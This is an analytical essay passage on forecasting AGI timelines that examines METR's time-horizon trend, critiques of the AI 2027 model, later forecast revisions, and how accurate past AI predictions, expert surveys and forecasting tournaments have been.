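The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human professionals need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes for a three-hour task.

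According to Understanding AI, the 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth towards the end.

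Suppose a forecaster decides that the important threshold is a working year, or 2,000 hours. The time needed to reach it is

time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The horizon has to grow by a factor of 667 from GPT-5's three hours, which is about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 3.1 years and end in autumn 2028. At seven months, it would take 5.5 years and end in early 2031.

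The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster compares. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the horizon doubled about every 5.3 months, but between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 it doubled every three months. Extending the second rate gives a date at the end of 2027, though two models are a weak basis for a trend. The measure can also change, as it did in January 2026, when METR (2026) released new estimates using more tasks and the growth trend looked a little different.

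Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the faster rate is real by fitting several curves to past data on four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. This is a good reason to prefer the faster rate for recent years, but it can't show how long that rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* lists three possibilities: AI could outgrow the tests without becoming AGI, the rapid pace could be temporary, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s.

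### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear goals, and a computer can score most of them. Real projects are messier. METR's original paper listed 16 features that make a task harder for AI, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear measures of success. Models did worse on tasks with more of these features, but they improved about as fast on them as on the other tasks. That suggests the trend may also hold for real work, though from a lower starting point.

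OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for estimating the gap. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore about three hours, which GPT-5 had reached on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. If the example above starts from October 2026 instead, the horizon reaches a working year in late 2029 at the faster rate and in spring 2032 at the slower one.

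The same data are evidence of rapid growth. In March, the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon on OpenAI's work more than doubled in seven months. But success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The average can cross a threshold long before the weakest skill does, and a company that wants to replace its researchers needs agents with all the skills the work requires.

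### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its appendices forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set the threshold at an 80% time horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Lifland's figure is about 80 times higher, or 6.3 doublings, which adds more than two years if each doubling takes four months.

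The shape of the curve mattered more. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist's examination of the code, explains that the model began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Even infinitely many of them take only

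4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach different thresholds from a starting horizon of 15 minutes. These times don't include the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Threshold, in working time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
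|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| One year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| A million years | 148 months | 44 months |

On the faster curve, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic hardly matters, because the curve's assumed shape determines the date. titotal describes a test by a Reddit user who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full simulation, which also varied the other inputs, still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder to arrive, although the median moved to 2035.

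The forecasters argued that the step from one-week tasks to one-year tasks requires fewer new skills than the step from one hour to one week. This is plausible for people, but titotal doubts that it holds for language models, which learn from examples and have seen far more short tutorials than year-long projects. Neither side had measurements to settle this. The forecasters also used the same 10% figure in every simulation, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

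With only 11 data points, many curves fit. titotal drew six, each with a story to justify it, and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about the 80% time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
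| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The steepest curve has already proved wrong as a forecast of superhuman coders, because as of August 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters still expected coding to be automated at a later date. The other curves are still harder to tell apart.

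titotal found that a graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a wrong value for the newest AI model, left out the two oldest ones and described each doubling as 15% easier, when the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the forecasting model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. He then plotted actual simulation runs and agreed that the graph did not represent them. Others on the project had meanwhile compared new AI systems with the published curve and treated a good match as weak evidence for the forecast.

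Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, thanked titotal with a $500 bounty and promised corrections. They still said that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that publishing an imperfect model lets other people find its mistakes. Both replies are reasonable. titotal's criticisms show that the model gave little support to its dates, but those dates could still be right.

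### Grading the scenario and revising the dates

Lifland released an updated model in mid-2025 that made his median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's AGI forecast had also moved, from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In December the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

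The scenario also made enough concrete predictions to check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until late 2027.

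The individual predictions behind the total varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. For the overall grade, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose an averaging method that gives about 65%, whereas counting every prediction equally gives 75%.

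The mistaken graph affected the grading too. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Someone who checked progress against the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, although progress was close to what the model had forecast.

By spring the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported two main changes to the inputs. Measurements of newer models had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the threshold for an automated coder from a time horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and at four months per doubling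 it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months and set the threshold at 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

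That calculation is sensitive to its starting value. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months and a date of spring 2029. But METR said in February 2026 that its result was probably too low, because many developers refused to take part in a study that required them to do some tasks without AI. The forecasters were encouraged that their revenue and time-horizon methods gave dates similar to those from uplift.

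| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

### METR's report and the return to 2027

The November forecast followed an 11-week investigation in which METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, by the main estimate, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles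 from many benchmarks.

In spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the evidence for a jump in ability at Anthropic came from a single model, and that the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later examined more models and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research.

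Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

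Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's report to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Starting from a factor of 1.9 and keeping four-fifths of the extra 0.9 gives nearly the same figure, but starting from 1.4 gives only about 1.3. The forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

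Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. An event with a 4% probability sometimes happens, but it should also make people doubt the model. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, in which case they would have given the speed-up a 30% probability. After seeing it, they should put the chance that the model is wrong at

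(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 45%

One of the November methods kept the old model and discarded every simulation that did not match the inferred speed-up. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That date depends on the model being right about why progress is fast, but the forecasters looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

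The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report about their own work. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, but people often misjudge their own productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, as Sarma and colleagues recount, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, so the trial is little evidence about today's productivity, but it is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

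### Why forecasters should not expect to move in one direction

The April update carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" There is a mathematical reason to expect this from a good forecaster. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 40% and is waiting for an important test result. They think there is a 25% chance of a strong result, which would raise their probability to 70%, and a 75% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 30%. The average of their possible future probabilities is

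0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

A forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If that average were 50%, they would already have grounds for believing 50% and should say so now. Someone who expects their next revision to go the same way as all the earlier ones should make it today. Between 2020 and early 2026, the crowd forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, which suggests people were adjusting too slowly.

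The rule applies to the average change, not to the most likely direction of change. In the example, a fall is three times as likely as a rise but only a third as large. The rule also applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can drift even when the forecaster has made no error. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median moves one year later for each year it doesn't arrive. But waiting can't explain Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025, because his date moved by about three years in less than one year.

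Large swings in forecasts can be rational, since a surprise should change people's minds. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. That is fair if their statements were good evidence, but many well-informed people had not drawn this conclusion. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

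A forecaster should also expect their probability for an event to change only so much. Starting from a probability *p*, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*). From 50%, this allows about six changes of 20 percentage points. A forecaster can exceed the limit once through bad luck, but one who often exceeds it is reacting too strongly to news. Applying this test to the *AI 2027* group would require tracking their probability for a single event, such as an automated coder before 2028, because medians don't contain enough information.

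Their published ranges allow a rougher check. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. That looks rather narrow, given that his median had moved by about two years since the December model. Lifland's interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is easily wide enough to include his later change. But he had given only a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, and three months later he thought a more difficult milestone was likely that year. The group also said in August that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. These swings suggest that the true uncertainty was much larger than the movement between any two medians, and too large for a single year to summarise well.

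### The 2027 forecast against tests of research and work

A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose promising questions, invent methods and notice when a result is wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested some of these skills directly. Models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

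The six models that Epoch AI tested on its own regular work also fell short. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so they can mislead people about how close full automation is.

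These results are compatible with METR's because METR measured how fast a company with human researchers is moving, while Epoch AI measured how well models do without them. People were still directing research at Anthropic, and AI can double their pace by writing code and running experiments, even if it invents nothing important on its own. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to succeed without human researchers.

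The Epoch tests covered only one invention and 11 tasks, and they used models available to outsiders, whereas METR saw scores for stronger internal models. Abilities can also improve quickly from a low level. The 15% would pass 100% in 11 months if it doubled every four months, but nobody has measured such a doubling time, and one result isn't enough to estimate it.

Further acceleration is uncertain too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. In September, before METR published its figures, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that he might be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if he is right, a superhuman AI researcher could still arrive through ordinary rapid progress.

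The evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility, but calling the milestone likely that year is harder to justify. This is because the public tests closest to an independent researcher's work show large gaps, and most of the evidence for faster progress is not public. Someone who trusts METR's reading of the private evidence can reasonably give a higher probability than someone who relies on what outsiders can check.

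### What the forecasting methods lack

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, found that AGI forecasting lacks much of what makes other forecasting trustworthy. No forecast of AGI has come true yet, so nobody can measure how well calibrated the methods are on such questions. Few independent researchers have tried to reproduce the influential models, check their code for errors or test how much the results change under other assumptions. Small changes to uncertain inputs can shift some of these models' dates by decades.

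The measurements that the forecasts rely on are also weak. Developers train models to do well on popular tests, and questions sometimes leak into the training data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the questions before. Tests also become too easy to measure further progress, so forecasters can no longer use them to extend a trend. And forecasters who extend a trend line assume that the past pattern will continue, so this method can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

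Sarma and colleagues rate the common signals for robustness, which covers their consistency and independence but not how accurately they predict a year. They give a high rating to investment, growth in computing power and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, get a medium rating, and specific dates get a low one. The claim that AGI has become more likely in the near term therefore has firmer support than a prediction that it will arrive in 2027 or 2031.

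The review recommends that independent groups test influential models and compare their predictions with events. titotal, a physicist working in his spare time, showed why this is useful when he found errors that a much-publicised project had missed. Sarma and colleagues also want companies to track how much AI contributes to their own research and share the results. They warn that greater automation doesn't prove that progress is faster, because it may only be keeping progress at its old pace. METR addressed this problem by measuring improvement in the models themselves, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence other forecasters could see.

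## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Most of the dates in *AI 2027* and similar forecasts are still in the future, but many older predictions can now be checked. Since 2022 forecasters have also made numerical predictions on hundreds of questions about AI, and the answers to some are now known. Enthusiasts in the 1960s expected far too much. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, though they correctly expected little effect on the whole economy so far.

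### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In the same year I. J. Good, whose argument about self-improving machines Chalmers later developed, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon was wrong. Good claimed only that the odds were better than even, so the outcome counts less against him. Minsky's "generation" is vague, but by any reasonable reading it ended long ago.

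Sceptics made the opposite mistake. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, recalled in a talk that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was arguing by 1965 that AI had nearly reached its limit. Two years later a chess program beat Dreyfus. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be able to do many other things. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

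Quotations like these are a poor sample, because people remember the boldest predictions. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions of the period. Most of his respondents seem to have expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, so the field was probably less hopeful than Simon and Minsky.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

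*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's view if the source was a survey. A survey of dozens of scientists therefore counted as much as one journalist's guess.

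Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for such predictions. They rejected the first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the second, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

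They also concluded that experts were indistinguishable from everyone else, and people often repeat this finding. It came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a philosophical argument, for example. Good and Kurzweil therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

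| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, either because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

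The tendency to say "about twenty years" remains after the correction, but it is weaker evidence against current forecasts than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed by then, so the failed predictions exclude any that named a later year. The tendency also doesn't show that the latest person to say "twenty years" is wrong, because if AGI ever arrives, some people will have said it about twenty years beforehand.

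Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback doesn't depend on the faulty column. Experts predict well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people forecasting AGI had neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress through steady work, which managers can often forecast, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved 14 years later with the help of AI. They had thought that nobody could say when a proof would come, though the problem's age suggested that one wasn't close.

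### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect forecasts that it could later check against events. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part worked in teams, exchanged arguments and gave probabilities. Hadshar notes that they stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened with AI.

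| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 2.3% by 3.8 points if the event happens, and a forecast of 8.6% by 2.5 points. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have lost only 0.7 points.

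Each of the four results favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of two to four. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so multiplying the factors, which gives about 65, overstates the evidence.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

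Yet individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. A forecaster who assumed no change would still have missed the olympiad medal.

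### The AI Impacts surveys

Most AI researchers have never entered a forecasting tournament, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed those who publish at leading venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the first three surveys. The fourth took place in December 2024 but wasn't published until September 2026. For that survey, the dates below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

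| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the gap. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation", or of companies adopting the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility. The question about all occupations also followed questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about examples may make people more cautious. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

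Forecasts also depended on how a question was worded. Half the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent who was asked for a year said machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people in 20 years, while the median respondent who was asked for a probability gave a 30% chance of this happening within 20 years. For the automation of every occupation, the first method gave a 50% chance in 70 years, but the second gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

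Neither method is obviously better. Adamczewski combines all the versions and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found evidence that people have reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one. A reader who saw only "2047" would think researchers expected full automation much sooner than their combined answers imply. The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

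Survey results also depend on who responds. In 2024 about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. Sarma and colleagues caution that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. For the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups of researchers they could check. Dates still vary between samples. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists two small surveys from 2013 with medians of 2040 and 2050, both well before the 2061 median in the much larger 2016 survey.

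### Mathematics as a test

Nobody can yet say which of these dates for full automation is most accurate, but the surveys also asked about particular tasks. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by December 2024 the median estimate for solving such a problem was about 2054.

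In September 2026, only 21 months after the survey, AI solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

A median of 2054 doesn't show how likely the respondents thought 2026 was, but Todd, who generally expected faster progress than most forecasters, put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had assumed a system might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack the insight to solve new ones. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

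The researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house, and much longer for it to publish in a top mathematics journal. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, but electricians still wire houses. Moving every date in the survey earlier by the same amount would not have fixed this, because the researchers misjudged which tasks are hard for AI. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how much it helps AI that a computer can check a proof.

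### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts every month to see how views change and who turns out to be right. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys the public. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, came out in November 2025. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

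In one of its first questions, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then say that each description fitted best. It reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

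A respondent's probability of rapid change can equal the average share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody would. The average share they expect is 51%, the same as their probability. But the most likely share is 100%, and they could reasonably have given that answer. Nobody knows how respondents read the question, so the Institute was right to change its report in December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid description.

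Critics also thought the "slow" description was too ambitious, because it included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots that could make coffee in some homes, and the survey had no option for less progress. People involved in the survey replied that respondents were asked to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less could choose "slow", and that some panel members thought AI had already reached that level. The objection is now weaker for programming, where METR's 50% time horizon has passed eight hours. But the label "slow" may still have led respondents to treat a large advance as the least they should expect.

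In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On Nate Silver's ten-level scale, the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, so the shift was modest. Superforecasters also gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, compared with 2050 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a median of 2060 for an advanced AI system, compared with 2046 for domain experts. The participants and definitions differ between the two studies, but superforecasters no longer seem to be the more sceptical group on dates.

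The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon soon looked too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run average. A four-month doubling time would have produced a forecast of more than six hours. The experts seem to have used the older trend when faster growth was already visible.

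### Comparing forecasters and company leaders

Todd, who is a member of the panel, compared his own forecasts and other people's with about 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
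| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were too low, but most other people's were even lower. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. *AI 2027*, which seemed extreme when it was published, was among the more accurate forecasts, although progress was somewhat slower than in its scenario.

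Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the forecasts were on record before the results came in, and not all the results are benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the test. Revenue beat the forecasts too, and training for a test doesn't win paying customers. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

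He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the odds of solving a problem, starting from a score of 2%. After four generations the score is about 25%, and after four more it is about 84%. Someone who looks only at the first gain, from 2% to 4%, may expect the next few to be equally small.

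Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, though Todd thinks they were just slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had graded five well-known predictions and counted four as missed. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. The only successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at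 the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

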